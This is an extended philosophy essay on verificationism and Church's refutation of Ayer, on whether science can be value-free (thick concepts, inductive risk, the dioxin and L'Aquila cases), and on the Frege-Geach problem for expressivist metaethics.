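Ayer's weaker requirement, that some observation be relevant to a sentence's truth, depends on what "relevant" means. In 1936 he proposed that a sentence passes if, together with some other premises, it entails an observation statement that those premises don't entail alone. A law such as "all swans are white" passes easily, because together with "this is a swan" it entails "this is white", which "this is a swan" doesn't entail alone.

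Ayer had put no restriction on the other premises, so, as Isaiah Berlin pointed out, "the Absolute is lazy" passes the test. Together with the premise "if the Absolute is lazy, this is white", it entails "this is white", which the added premise alone does not entail. The same method works for any sentence, as Ayer conceded in a new introduction in 1946.

That introduction contains a more careful definition in two parts:

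- A statement is directly verifiable if it is an observation statement, or if together with one or more observation statements it entails a further observation statement that they do not entail alone.
- A statement is indirectly verifiable if together with certain other premises it entails a directly verifiable statement that they do not entail alone. Each of those premises must be analytic, directly verifiable, or independently shown to be indirectly verifiable.

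A statement that is not analytic then has literal meaning only if it is directly or indirectly verifiable. This stops Berlin's trick, because nobody may use "if the Absolute is lazy, this is white" as a premise without first showing that it is analytic or verifiable. Ayer allowed analytic premises to accommodate theories about things nobody can observe. Scientists can supply a "dictionary" that connects the terms of such a theory to observations, and he thought metaphysicians had none.

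### Church's proof

The definition lasted three years. Church (1949), in *Alfred Jules Ayer, Language, Truth and Logic*, a two-page review by the American logician Alonzo Church, showed that it excludes almost nothing. The proof needs three observation statements, O1, O2 and O3, none of which entails either of the others, and any sentence S. From these we build a compound, C:

(not-O1 and O2) or (O3 and not-S)

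Let O1 be "the apple is red", O2 "the kettle is hot", O3 "the window is open" and S "stealing is wrong". Then C is the sentence "Either the apple is not red and the kettle is hot, or the window is open and stealing is not wrong". This is an odd thing to say, but it is grammatical. The argument, which *What Hempel didn't say about Ayer* (2009) sets out for philosophy students, has four steps.

1. Combine C with O1. If the apple is red, the left half of C is false, so the right half must be true, and the window is open. O1 alone does not entail that the window is open. So C, together with one observation statement, entails a new one, and C is directly verifiable.
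2. Combine C with S. If stealing is wrong, the right half of C is false, so the left half must be true, and the kettle is hot. S and C together therefore entail O2.
3. Ask whether C entails O2 without any help from S. If it doesn't, S has made a difference. The only other premise was C, which step 1 showed to be directly verifiable. So S is indirectly verifiable.
4. Suppose instead that C does entail O2 by itself. Since the truth of either half is enough to make C true, each half must entail O2. In particular, "O3 and not-S" entails O2. But O3 alone does not, so not-S, together with an observation statement, entails a new one. That makes not-S directly verifiable.

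The example stops at step 3, because "the window is open" and "stealing is not wrong" do not together entail "the kettle is hot". "Stealing is wrong" is therefore indirectly verifiable, and the same reasoning shows that "the Absolute is lazy" is too. Step 4 covers cases like S = "the kettle is not hot", where not-S by itself entails O2.

Church showed only that either S or its negation passes the test. The Notre Dame handout claims that S itself always passes, on the ground that the negation of a directly verifiable statement is always verifiable. Ayer's definition doesn't guarantee that the negation is verifiable. But if we accept Hempel's point that a sentence and its negation are either both meaningful or both meaningless, S is meaningful whichever of the two passes.

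If Ayer replied, as Hempel did about "or", that the rules of logic don't apply to S unless S is a statement, we would have to know whether S can be true or false before applying the test, and the test was supposed to tell us that. Ayer himself had also used "the Absolute is lazy" as a premise in a valid deduction when he explained what was wrong with his first definition.

Church's proof doesn't support the claim that stealing is wrong, because a hot kettle is no evidence about the morality of theft. Ayer wanted to define what makes an observation relevant to a sentence, and Church showed that a sentence can meet the definition even when the observation is irrelevant to it.

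### Choosing a vocabulary

Hempel thought it useless to keep looking for a test that deductively linked single sentences of ordinary language to observations. He proposed instead to describe an "empiricist language" and count a sentence as meaningful if someone could translate it into that language. In its simplest form, the language contains logical words such as "not" and "all", words for observable features, and any word definable from these. "The Absolute is perfect" fails this test because nobody can define "the Absolute" in this way.

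But nobody can define "temperature" this way either. Suppose "this tea is at 90 degrees" means "if a thermometer is touching this tea, it registers 90". In the logic Hempel was using, an "if" sentence is true whenever its first part is false. So when no thermometer is touching the tea, this kind of definition implies that the tea is at 90 degrees and also that it is at 5 degrees.

Carnap's remedy was a conditional rule: if a thermometer is touching the tea, then the tea is at 90 degrees if and only if the thermometer reads 90. This avoids the absurdity, but it gives "temperature" a meaning only for things touching thermometers, and scientists have to extend it with further rules. Hempel loosened his requirements to allow such rules, and loosened them again for terms like "electric field", which get their meaning from a whole theory.

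Hempel acknowledged that whether a sentence counts as meaningful depends on the vocabulary and grammar we choose. Carnap, in *Testability and Meaning*, had likewise considered several requirements, each of which restricted the language differently. If "wrong" is not on the list of permitted words and can't be defined from them, moral judgments will fail the test. But this doesn't settle the dispute, because a moral realist will want to know why "wrong" was left off the list.

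### Does the principle pass its own test?

The best-known objection to the verification principle is that it fails its own test. The principle does not seem to be analytic, since someone can think that "stealing is wrong" is true and that no observation bears on it without contradicting himself. It is also hard to think of an observation that would bear on the principle. We could survey how people use the word "meaningful", but plenty of them would apply it to moral judgments. So if the principle is true, it seems to have no truth value, and therefore not to be true.

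The positivists replied that the principle is not a claim. Hempel called it a linguistic proposal, which is neither true nor false, and Ayer called it a definition. This answers the charge of self-contradiction, since a proposal can be acceptable without being true or false, as a proposal to drive on the left is.

But the test is a proposal, and readers can reject it. Ayer said that his definition was "not supposed to be entirely arbitrary", because people cannot understand a statement that fails it in the way they understand scientific hypotheses and common-sense statements. He admitted that this was unlikely to persuade any metaphysician, and that to get rid of metaphysics he would also need to examine particular metaphysical arguments in detail. Someone who thinks that moral judgments are true can agree that we don't understand them in quite the way we understand hypotheses about arsenic,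 because it doesn't follow that they are neither true nor false.

Hempel said the test should fit the cases where people already agree about what is intelligible, and should help us build a consistent general theory of knowledge. He applied the first standard when he said that any version of the test that denied meaning to descriptions of past events would be inadequate. But most people also find "torturing children is wrong" intelligible, and would say it is true. If common agreement is grounds for rejecting a version that excludes history, we need to know why it isn't also grounds for rejecting one that excludes ethics. Hempel could answer that people agree less about whether moral judgments state facts. That is true of philosophers, but then we would have to settle their disagreement about ethics before we could tell whether the test is adequate.

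The second standard gives scientists a reason to adopt the principle if it serves their purposes. In Carnap's terms, this is only a conditional value statement. If the positivists meant that everybody ought to adopt the principle whatever their aims, they were making an absolute value judgment, which on their own view is neither true nor false.

### Quine on testing sentences together

All these versions assume that we can ask what observations would count for or against each sentence on its own. The American philosopher W. V. Quine, who had studied the positivists closely and shared their empiricism, rejected this assumption in *Two Dogmas of Empiricism* (1951). He argued that statements about the world face experience "not individually but only as a corporate body".

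In an example of Hempel's, the hypothesis is that the germ that causes tuberculosis is rod-shaped. This does not by itself entail that anyone will see rods through a microscope. To predict that, we also need assumptions about how microscopes work and what is on the slide. If we see no rods, we know that either the hypothesis or one of the assumptions is false, but we can't work out which by logic alone. We might give up the hypothesis, or we might decide that the lens is faulty. Ayer had already noticed this in 1936, and it was his reason for denying that any hypothesis can be conclusively refuted.

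Quine concluded, much more radically, that we could keep any statement, whatever happened, if we made drastic enough changes to our other beliefs. Someone determined to believe that there are brick houses on Elm Street can walk down it, see none, and say that he is hallucinating. Quine also held that no statement is immune from revision. Some people had even proposed dropping the law of the excluded middle, which says that either a statement or its negation is true, to simplify quantum mechanics.

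If Quine is right, the positivists' sorting procedure fails at both main steps. The first step needs a boundary between analytic sentences and the rest, and Quine argued that nobody had drawn one. The second needs observations that bear on a single sentence, and on his view an observation bears on a sentence only through that sentence's connections with many others. He did allow for differences of degree. If we saw no houses on Elm Street, we would in practice give up the belief that there are houses there long before we revised our logic or physics.

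Quine may have exaggerated when he said that the unit of empirical significance is the whole of science. A smudged slide in a tuberculosis clinic gives nobody a reason to reconsider the date of the Battle of Hastings. Hempel eventually settled on a milder version in remarks he added to his article. He said that significance belongs to systems of sentences roughly the size of a scientific theory, and that it is better to compare these systems by degree, by how simple they are, how much they explain and predict, and how well the evidence supports them.

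This leaves room for moral judgments to have meaning, and Hilary Putnam later used Quine's argument to attack the separation of facts from values. But Quine's essay, which doesn't discuss ethics, also provides the basis for a new objection. Quine regarded science as a tool for predicting experience, and physical objects as "posits", things we assume to exist because doing so makes our theories simpler and our predictions better. In his view Homer's gods are posits too, only much less useful ones. A sceptic can therefore ask what the assumption that there are moral facts helps us to explain or predict, instead of asking whether "stealing is wrong" has meaning. If the answer is nothing, we may have no more reason to believe in moral facts than in Homer's gods. Moral realists can reply that moral beliefs aren't for making predictions, but the argument is now about what we have reason to believe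 in, not about meaning.

### Stars that nobody can check

Some claims are plainly factual although we could never check them. Because the expansion of the universe is speeding up, light leaving some distant galaxies today will never reach the earth, even though we can still see light that left them long ago. We ordinarily assume that the stars in those galaxies still exist, but somebody might suggest that stars vanish as soon as their light can no longer reach us. One of these views is true and the other is false, although nothing we could ever observe from here would tell us which.

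If a sentence had meaning only when we ourselves could check it, the claim about the stars would have none. The positivists usually applied a looser test. Schlick held that even a law of nature that prevents us from finding an answer is a merely empirical obstacle. Ayer held that events far away in space are observable in principle, because an observer's location is only a contingent fact. On this view the claim about the stars passes the test, since somebody near them could look.

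However, we can say what the observer would see only because we already understand what it is for a star to exist in a place where we are not. This makes it doubtful that our understanding comes from a method of verification, as Schlick thought. Our reason for believing that the stars are there also comes from the simplicity of physical laws rather than from the observer. Laws that apply everywhere are simpler than laws with a special clause about stars out of our sight, and this is the kind of reason Quine described.

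The stars show that a claim can be true when nobody here can check it, but they don't show that moral claims are like this. A moral realist might hope that wrongness, like the stars, is real but out of sight. We can say what someone near the star would see, but it is much less clear what someone standing next to a thief would see that Wittgenstein's book of all the facts had left out.

### What the positivists got right

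The positivists still have defenders. The blogger Scott Alexander (2013), in *A defense of logical positivism (yes, really)*, grants that their criteria don't work as stated, but thinks the positivists were pointing at "a cluster of correct things". He compares them to the ancient philosophers who said everything was made of atoms. Those philosophers were wrong about light, among other things, but they were closer to the truth than their rivals. In the same way, he thinks meaningful statements divide into something like science and something like logic, even if nobody can say exactly where the boundaries are.

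When a statement seems to belong to neither group, he takes that as a warning to examine it more closely. He says that such statements usually turn out to be bad, and that when one doesn't, he understands it better for having tried to work out what it means. This is a good habit, and none of the objections to the principle count against it. If someone says that factory farming is unnatural, it helps to ask what we would expect to find if that were true. The answer may be a fact about hens, or there may be nothing we would expect to find.

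Alexander's treatment of morality is less convincing. He says that the definition of a moral system, such as utilitarianism, is a tautology, and that his brain's endorsement of the system on reflection is an empirical observation. He admits that this isn't quite what most people want from morality, and suggests that what they want is probably meaningless. But people who ask whether utilitarianism is correct already know that some brains endorse it. Alexander needs more than the positivists' test to dismiss the rest of their question as meaningless, because by his own account some statements that fail the test turn out to be fine.

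When a reader suggested justifying positivism by its results, such as moving money from theology to clinical trials, Alexander replied that this might be circular, since he would be counting the loss of theology as a success because theology fails the positivists' test. Another reader, Alex Theisen, noticed a shift between two senses of "meaningless". Positivists may define the word as they like, but they cannot then assume that anything "meaningless" in their sense is not worth discussing.

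None of this refutes emotivism. Ayer insisted in 1946 that his view of ethics did not depend on the rest of his book and was "valid on its own account". He may be right, because someone can reject the verification principle and still think that "stealing is wrong" expresses disapproval and states nothing, perhaps because of how people argue about morality once they agree on the facts. Emotivists can no longer argue that moral judgments cannot be true just because no observation bears on them, but that does not make any moral judgment true.

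## Can technical questions be kept free of value judgments?

The American philosopher Hilary Putnam argues in *The Collapse of the Fact/Value Dichotomy and Other Essays* (2002) that facts and values are "entangled", meaning that people often have to rely on evaluations to describe the world. He rejects both the positivists' test of meaning and their picture of science, which someone could accept without the test. In that picture, researchers establish the facts without making any value judgments and leave questions of value to others.

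Putnam objects to what he calls a dichotomy, on which every meaningful judgment must be either factual or evaluative and the evaluative ones are beyond the reach of reason. He accepts that we can distinguish ethical judgments from other judgments. We can do the same with chemical judgments, and nobody concludes that all the non-chemical ones have something important in common. He compares this with how we can still use the word "analytic" after Quine. "All bachelors are unmarried" is still true by virtue of its meaning, but we needn't suppose that every other truth is a plain report of observation.

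Putnam also complains that the positivists thought carefully about facts but gave little thought to values. Once they accepted that we can only test whole theories, they could no longer treat a successful test as proof that a theory contains no value judgments. This removes a reason for thinking that science is free of values, but Putnam still needs examples to show that science involves them. He gives two kinds.

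### Simplicity and other epistemic values

Epistemic values, such as simplicity, coherence and success in prediction, are the standards people use to judge theories and beliefs. Astronomers rely on simplicity when they judge that stars still exist after their light can no longer reach us. Carnap spent much of his time from the early 1950s trying to replace such judgments with a mechanical rule, and Putnam reports that the attempt failed.

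A positivist could answer that simplicity is only a means to truth. "Prefer simple theories if you want true ones" is then a conditional value statement, which Carnap counted as empirical. Putnam, following the philosopher Roderick Firth, replies that to find out how often simple theories turn out to be true, we need to know which theories are true, and we decide that partly by how simple and coherent they are. We use these standards even when we trust laboratory records over legends. Putnam accepts that this justification is circular but thinks it is good enough.

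If he is right, our inability to justify moral standards without relying on some of them is not a defect peculiar to morality. But standards can share this feature without being equally reliable. Astronomers who chose a theory for its simplicity can use it to predict an eclipse, and people who care nothing for simplicity can see whether the eclipse happens. It is harder to think of a comparable test that would show that a moral theory is mistaken.

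Gerhard Schurz, a German philosopher of science, defends value neutrality, the demand that scientists justify their claims without relying on non-epistemic fundamental values, such as wealth or power. Such values may still influence which questions scientists study and what people do with the results. In *Hypothetical value judgements*, Schurz grants that science depends on epistemic values but considers this irrelevant to neutrality. To refute him, a critic has to show that moral or practical values affect how scientists decide what is true.

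### Is "cruel" a description?

Putnam's other examples are thick concepts, which both describe and evaluate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts* lists "kind", "tactful", "selfish" and "cruel" among them, and contrasts them with thin concepts such as "right" and "bad". A historian may call a monarch cruel to explain why his subjects rebelled. But if someone tells you that your child's teacher is very cruel, they don't need to add that he is a bad teacher.

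Noncognitivists have often tried to divide such words into a factual description and an attitude. To do this for "cruel", they must give the description without using "cruel" or a synonym. R. M. Hare, who thought that moral judgments prescribe actions, suggested something like "causing someone to suffer deeply". Putnam replies that surgeons caused terrible pain before there were anaesthetics, but they were not usually being cruel. And someone who deliberately leads a gifted young person into debauchery, so that the gift comes to nothing, may be very cruel even if the victim never feels obvious pain. We could add that the harm must be done for no good reason, but "good reason" is itself evaluative.

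John McDowell generalised from cases like these, doubting that people who apply a thick concept are always responding to a feature of the world that is there whatever anybody values. If he is right, someone who did not understand why people object to cruelty could memorise a list of cruel acts but wouldn't know what to say about the surgeon. Bernard Williams thought that an outsider, such as an anthropologist, could learn to use a people's thick concepts without sharing their values, but only by imagining how things look to someone who does. A sadist who uses "cruel" correctly is therefore not a counterexample to McDowell's view, since he knows what other people mind about and may enjoy it for that reason.

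Hare also discussed the word "rude", using an example from the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg. A boy in a classroom spits in another boy's face, and the second boy hits him. The teacher tells the second boy that hitting was rude, and he later says to the first, with a grin, "I will grant you that, it was rude." Hare took this to show that people can accept the description without the disapproval. Putnam thinks the boy could just as well mean that rudeness is bad but that sometimes a person deserves it. On that reading, "it is sometimes right to be rude" is worth saying, whereas "it is sometimes right to go to a restaurant" is not.

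Simon Blackburn's argument for separating the two parts is harder to answer. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Thick Ethical Concepts*, he and many other writers think a thick term can be favourable in one context and unfavourable in another. A critic might praise a comedy as "deliciously cruel", for example. If the attitude varies while the word keeps its meaning, the attitude seems to be something the speaker adds.

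Daniel Elstein and Thomas Hurka proposed in 2009 that the descriptive part need not pick out the right acts by itself. On their approach, calling an act "cruel" would mean roughly that the act is bad and that some feature of the way the agent harms somebody makes it bad, though the word doesn't specify which feature. To decide whether the surgeon is cruel, we have to judge whether inflicting pain in his circumstances is bad, so McDowell is right that we need to evaluate. But the only evaluative word in the analysis is the thin word "bad".

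According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's survey (2016), how thick terms combine evaluation with description is still an open question. The splitters have a plausible account of what "cruel" means, but it doesn't give the positivists the factual question they needed, one that people could answer without any view about what is bad. Even on Elstein and Hurka's account, answering "Was the emperor cruel?" requires such a view.

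We can often replace a question that involves a value judgment with one that doesn't, such as how many people an emperor executed and on what charges. Schurz, following Hare, thinks that separating facts from evaluation is more a matter of will than of ability. He points out that researchers who want to know which measures reduce rape need a descriptive definition of it. This is good advice, but researchers who want their results to bear on what people care about also have to judge whether the definition covers the right cases.

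### How sure is sure enough?

Thick concepts are rare in chemistry, but an argument by Richard Rudner, an American philosopher of science, applies there too. In *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, Rudner (1953) starts from the premise that scientists accept and reject hypotheses. Evidence never makes a hypothesis completely certain, so a scientist who accepts one has decided that the evidence is strong enough. Rudner argues that how strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. Philosophers call this the argument from inductive risk.

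We can put numbers on it. Let p be the probability that a hypothesis is true, A the cost of accepting it if it is false, and R the cost of rejecting it if it is true. Suppose that correct decisions cost nothing. Then the expected costs are:

- for accepting the hypothesis, (1 − p) × A;
- for rejecting it, p × R.

Accepting has the lower expected cost when (1 − p) × A is less than p × R. Rearranging this gives the rule:

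accept only if p > A/(A + R)

In one of Rudner's examples, the hypothesis is that a drug does not contain a lethal quantity of a toxic ingredient. If the manufacturer accepts it when it is false, patients may die, and if he rejects it when it is true, he throws away a good batch. Suppose the first mistake is 99 times as bad as the second. He should then accept the hypothesis only if its probability is above 99/(99 + 1), or 0.99. Rudner's other example is a batch of belt buckles. If selling a bad batch is about as bad as scrapping a good one, the threshold is 1/(1 + 1), or 0.5. A probability of 0.95 is therefore enough for the buckles but not for the drug. No test of the drug could show that the ratio should be 99 to 1 rather than 9 to 1.

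Rudner thought the point applied to all of science. He wondered how sure the scientists who built the atomic bomb wanted to be, before they set off the first one, that it would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction. He also noted that statisticians usually use a few standard significance levels, such as 5%, to limit how often a test reports an effect when there is none. He quoted a textbook that said there was "nothing sacred" about these levels.

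### Can scientists just report the probability?

Richard Jeffrey, in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (1956), agrees with Rudner's reasoning but denies his premise that scientists accept hypotheses. His example is a batch of polio vaccine that may contain active virus. Suppose the probability that it is safe is 0.97. A doctor inoculating children might need 0.99, while a vet inoculating pet monkeys might be content with 0.8. If the scientist accepts the hypothesis that the vaccine is safe, she makes the wrong decision for the doctor, and if she rejects it, she makes the wrong one for the vet. The problem is worse for a law of physics, which people will use for purposes nobody has thought of yet. Jeffrey concludes that the scientist should report the 0.97 and let the doctor and the vet decide for themselves.

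He admits that science doesn't appear to work this way. Textbooks list Maxwell's equations, the basic laws of electricity and magnetism, without giving their probabilities.

Rudner had already thought of this reply. He said that a scientist who reports a probability of 0.97 has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 0.97, and must have decided that the evidence for that hypothesis was strong enough. Jeffrey answered that scientists should not accept hypotheses about probabilities either, but he considered this one of the strongest objections to his view. He added that the objection may apply even to Carnap's theory, which treats the degree to which evidence supports a hypothesis as a matter of logic. Someone still has to choose among the many possible ways of measuring support, and Carnap called this choice a practical decision.

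Douglas, in *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science*, revives Rudner's objection and says that, as far as she knows, his critics never addressed it. Jeffrey did, but only in a paragraph, and Schurz gives a fuller answer. Suppose a scientist thinks the risk of error is 5% but is only 95% sure that it lies between 4% and 6%. People deciding what to do can use the 5% or, to be careful, consider both 4% and 6%. Schurz says that further levels of doubt would make no practical difference, so the regress stops. This seems right when scientists have such figures, but often they don't.

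Heather Douglas has a better argument, which concerns choices scientists make before they have any probability to report. In a study completed in 1978, researchers gave three groups of rats different doses of dioxin, a toxic chemical, and kept a fourth group as a control. After two years they killed the rats and examined slides of their livers for tumours. Over the next 14 years, three other teams re-examined the slides and reached different conclusions about how many rats had cancer. If pathologists count too many doubtful slides as cancerous, dioxin will look more dangerous than it is, and regulators may impose needless costs on industry. If they count too few, regulators may leave people exposed to it. One of the later readings, which industry sponsored, helped weaken water-quality standards in Maine.

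Schurz says that scientists should mark the borderline slides and leave them out. Imagine 50 rats, of which 10 clearly have tumours, 34 clearly don't and 6 are doubtful. The cancer rate is 32% if we count the doubtful rats as having tumours and 20% if we count them as healthy. If we leave them out, it is 10 out of 44, or about 23%. Leaving them out is therefore another choice that affects the result, and someone has to decide which slides are doubtful. It would be better to report all three figures, in the spirit of Schurz's own demand that scientists disclose every risk of error.

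Disclosure has limits, though. Researchers who study causes of death often rely on death certificates, which are sometimes wrong. Douglas points out that nobody knows how often they misreport soft-tissue sarcoma, a rare cancer. Schurz would have the researchers disclose this uncertainty. They should, but a regulator who asks for their best estimate will still need an estimate.

The choice of significance level raises a similar problem. In a study of a given size, a stricter level means fewer false alarms but more missed effects. Schurz replies that researchers can reduce both by using more animals. He calculates that if dioxin raises the cancer rate from 15% to 30%, using 2,000 rats in each group instead of 100 could reduce both risks to far below 0.01%. Whether that reduction is worth killing 20 times as many rats is another question of value.

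In *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, Katie Steele thinks that critics were right to find fault with Rudner's argument, but that scientists who advise policymakers must still make value judgments for practical reasons. This fits the examples, since a physicist can go decades without deciding whether a law is true, but someone advising the state of Maine has to say something that officials can use.

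### Advice that begins with "if"

Schurz wants scientists to give advice, as long as they make it conditional. The person who will use the advice supplies the aim, and the scientist works out the means. The advice then has the form "if you want this, and you think it worth these side effects, do that". This is Carnap's conditional value statement with the side effects added. Schurz insists on mentioning them because people who hear only about the aim may agree to something they would reject if they knew the side effects.

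Schurz gives an example from the Covid-19 pandemic. In December 2020 the Leopoldina, Germany's national academy of sciences, said that a hard lockdown was "absolutely necessary" from a scientific point of view. He objects that this doesn't follow from facts about infection alone, because it also requires a judgment about how much freedom people should give up for their health. A year later the academy described two options, a strict lockdown for everyone and restrictions only for the unvaccinated. People who disagreed with the academy's preference could then choose the other option without denying the science.

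His main case is the earthquake that killed more than 300 people in the Italian town of L'Aquila on 6 April 2009. Tremors had preceded it, and the public had heard that there was no cause for alarm. In 2012 a court sentenced six earthquake experts and a government official to several years in prison. The experts said they had only described the tremors as within the normal range. In 2014 an appeal court acquitted the experts but upheld the conviction of the official, who had given the media the reassuring message.

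Schurz thinks the experts should have stated the risk and explained what it meant for people with different priorities. Suppose staying at home during an earthquake would be C times as bad as leaving home for a few days. If the probability of an earthquake is q, it is better to leave when q × C is greater than 1. At a risk of 5%, people should leave if C is more than 20. In another of Schurz's examples, the risk rises from 0.5% to 1%, so the value of C above which people should leave falls from 200 to 100. A mother with small children (C = 150) should now leave, while a farmer with animals to feed (C = 30) should still stay. Neither a general all-clear nor a general evacuation would be right for both of them.

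Schurz says that if the experts did give a plain all-clear, they were doing what Rudner and Douglas recommend. This is unfair to both. Rudner wanted scientists to be precise about their value judgments, and Douglas wants more open discussion of them, while an all-clear hides them. The disagreement is about whose values should set the threshold. When people can act separately, as the mother and the farmer can, Schurz has the better answer. But Maine can't have a different water standard for each person. Legislators can choose the standard, but the estimates they choose from already depend on how somebody read the slides.

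### Does neutrality depend on noncognitivism?

Some of the best-known arguments for keeping values out of science relied on the view that value judgments aren't true or false. Franco's *A History of Metaethics and Values in Science* traces this view through the philosophers of science Herbert Feigl, Carl Hempel and Ernest Nagel. Feigl, who admired Stevenson's emotivism, argued in 1950 that scientists can settle their disputes by shared methods, but people who disagree about ends may have nothing left except persuasion, compromise, separation or force. Hempel wrote in 1960 that a judgment like "killing is evil" expresses a standard and asserts nothing, so no scientific test could confirm it.

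Nagel tried to avoid relying on any such view. He distinguished characterising something from appraising it. A doctor who says that a patient is anaemic is characterising the patient's blood by an accepted standard, and need not add that anaemia is bad. Nagel thought a social scientist could use "deceitful" or "irrational" in the same way. In 1974 Robert Alexander objected that Nagel's approach still assumes that a characterisation never entails an appraisal, which some philosophers deny. Philippa Foot, for example, had argued that if behaviour causes offence by showing a lack of respect, it follows that it is rude, whether or not the speaker minds.

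Alexander suggested a simpler defence. Even if facts do entail value judgments, a scientist's job is to describe, explain and predict, and she can do that without drawing every conclusion that follows from her results. Paul Franco objects that Alexander assumes we can separate believing a hypothesis from acting on it, which Rudner's argument puts in doubt. The objection is fair, but it doesn't make Alexander's defence depend on noncognitivism, since someone could believe that stealing is really wrong and still accept his account of a scientist's job.

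Schurz's defence does depend on the claim that nobody can establish fundamental values as objectively as scientists establish facts. His reason is that the highest principles of moral theories are either almost empty or very controversial. A noncognitivist would agree with his claim, but so could a moral realist who thinks moral truths are hard to prove. The value-free ideal got much of its support from noncognitivism in the 1950s and 1960s, but people can defend neutrality without noncognitivism.

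### How much of the positivists' division survives?

Rudner's argument depends on the difference between evidence and values, since p comes from the evidence while A and R measure how bad the mistakes would be. Carnap separated probabilities from values in much the same way in his 1958 formula for choosing an action. Douglas, who wants scientists to use moral values in their reasoning, says that evidence and values are "different things" and that nobody can derive an "ought" from an "is". So even critics of the positivists accept this part of their view.

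Some technical questions depend on value judgments, and the positivists were wrong to suggest that none do. To find out whether dioxin causes cancer in rats at a given dose, for example, researchers had to make value judgments about how to classify doubtful slides. Other technical questions don't require any, such as whether 83 × 97 is 8,051, which can be checked with arithmetic alone. The positivists were also too quick to treat all evaluation as beyond reason, since judging that one theory is better than another is evaluation, and scientists do it well.

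Technical questions can be more tractable than questions of value even when value judgments help to decide them. Suppose two toxicologists agree that the probability that a chemical is safe is 0.9. One thinks that wrongly approving it would be 99 times as bad as wrongly banning it, and the other thinks it would be 4 times as bad. Their thresholds for approval are therefore 0.99 and 0.8, so the second would approve it and the first would not. If further tests raise the probability to 0.995, both will approve it, although they still disagree about how bad each mistake would be. Enough evidence can take a hypothesis past almost everybody's threshold, so people can agree on a technical question without agreeing on values. But further tests won't settle whether the right ratio is 99 to 1 or 4 to 1, and if that question has an answer, people will have to find it some other way.

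## Can a moral judgment be true or false?

Two toxicologists who disagree about how bad it is to approve a dangerous chemical will each think the other is mistaken. Emotivists say neither is, since moral judgments are neither true nor false. Ayer claimed that this view doesn't depend on the verification principle. If he was right, it has to be judged on its own merits, and its hardest problem comes from logic.

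### The cat and the little brother

Geach (1965), in *Assertion*, imagines a father reasoning about right and wrong. Slightly simplified, the argument runs:

1. Tormenting the cat is bad.
2. If tormenting the cat is bad, getting your little brother to torment the cat is bad.
3. So getting your little brother to torment the cat is bad.

The argument is valid, since nobody can consistently accept 1 and 2 and deny 3. But a speaker who says 2 doesn't condemn anything, and even someone who sees no harm in tormenting cats could agree to it. So if "bad" gets its meaning from being used to condemn, it means one thing in 1 and another after "if" in 2. The argument would then have the same fault as "Sam is at the bank; if Sam is at the bank, his feet are wet; so his feet are wet", where the first bank is a building and the second is the side of a river.

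Philosophers call this the Frege-Geach problem, because Geach took from Frege the point that a sentence can have the same content whether or not anyone is asserting it. The problem also arises outside "if" sentences. Someone who asks "Is tormenting the cat bad?" condemns nothing, yet "tormenting the cat is bad" answers the question. Schroeder (2008) points out in *What is the Frege-Geach Problem?* that "wrong" fits into every construction that "green" fits into, including "Max hopes that" and "Max wonders whether", and works the same way in each. If moral words had a different kind of meaning from descriptive ones, we would expect to notice a difference in at least one of these constructions.

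Hare gave the reply that most noncognitivists have followed since 1970. "Grass is green" and "grass is not green" are true in different circumstances, but "green" means the same in both, and the difference comes from "not". In the same way, "bad" could keep one meaning if a rule determined the attitude belonging to a longer sentence from the attitudes belonging to the shorter sentences in it. This shows what a solution would look like, but noncognitivists still have to find the rule, and it has to explain why Geach's argument is valid.

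### Attitudes towards attitudes

Most of the philosophers looking for such a rule are expressivists, modern noncognitivists who explain what a sentence means by describing the state of mind it expresses. On their view, "grass is green" expresses a belief, while "stealing is wrong" expresses something more like disapproval or a plan.

In 1984 Simon Blackburn proposed that a moral "if" sentence expresses an attitude towards other attitudes. On a version of his proposal, the father's second premise expresses disapproval of a combination, namely disapproving of tormenting the cat without disapproving of getting your brother to do it. Someone who accepts both premises and rejects the conclusion has the combination he disapproves of. Blackburn called this "a fractured sensibility".

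Mark van Roojen showed in 1996 that this makes too many arguments valid. Suppose we replace the second premise with "It is wrong to disapprove of tormenting the cat without disapproving of getting your brother to do it". On Blackburn's account this expresses the same attitude as the "if" sentence, so the new argument should also be valid. But it isn't, because someone who accepts the new premises and not the conclusion hasn't contradicted himself. He has only failed to live up to his own standards, like a person who thinks lying is wrong and lies.

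Allan Gibbard's method, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Embedding Problem Response Strategies* describes, avoids this result. Philosophers often describe a belief by the possibilities it rules out, so that the belief that it is raining rules out every possible world in which it is dry. Gibbard paired each possible world with each complete set of norms, meaning a set that classifies every kind of action as forbidden, permitted or required. A moral judgment rules out some of these pairs. For Geach's argument we can ignore the worlds and consider four sets of norms:

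- A forbids both tormenting the cat and getting your brother to do it.
- B forbids only tormenting the cat.
- C forbids only getting your brother to do it.
- D forbids neither.

The first premise rules out C and D, and the second rules out B. That leaves only A, which forbids getting your brother to torment the cat, so anyone who accepts the premises has ruled out every way of denying the conclusion. The worlds are included to handle sentences that mix fact and value, such as "either the cat is asleep or you are doing something wrong".

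However, a moral realist could use the same pairs to represent beliefs about moral facts, so Gibbard needs to explain why ruling out a set of norms is not just another belief, and how attitudes can conflict if they aren't beliefs. In later work he appealed to plans. *Is Gibbard a Realist?* gives the example of a man who has decided to court a woman and so cannot consistently intend not to court her. Intentions, like beliefs, can be inconsistent with each other, and Gibbard hopes to build the logic of moral sentences on that.

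### Where to put the "not"

If moral judgments express attitudes, the word "not" is harder to explain than "if". Unwin (1999) argues in *Quasi-Realism, Negation and the Frege-Geach Problem* that expressivists easily confuse accepting that something isn't wrong with merely failing to accept that it is. Someone who has never considered whether stealing is wrong doesn't think that it is, but he hasn't concluded that it is all right. A "not" can go in three places in "Jon thinks that stealing is wrong" but only two in "Jon disapproves of stealing". The last column of the table gives Schroeder's solution.

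| What Jon thinks | In terms of disapproval | In terms of "being for" |
|---|---|---|
| He thinks that stealing is wrong | He disapproves of stealing | He is for blaming people for stealing |
| He does not think that stealing is wrong | He does not disapprove of stealing | He is not for blaming people for stealing |
| He thinks that stealing is not wrong | ? | He is for not blaming people for stealing |
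| He thinks that not stealing is wrong | He disapproves of not stealing | He is for blaming people for not stealing |

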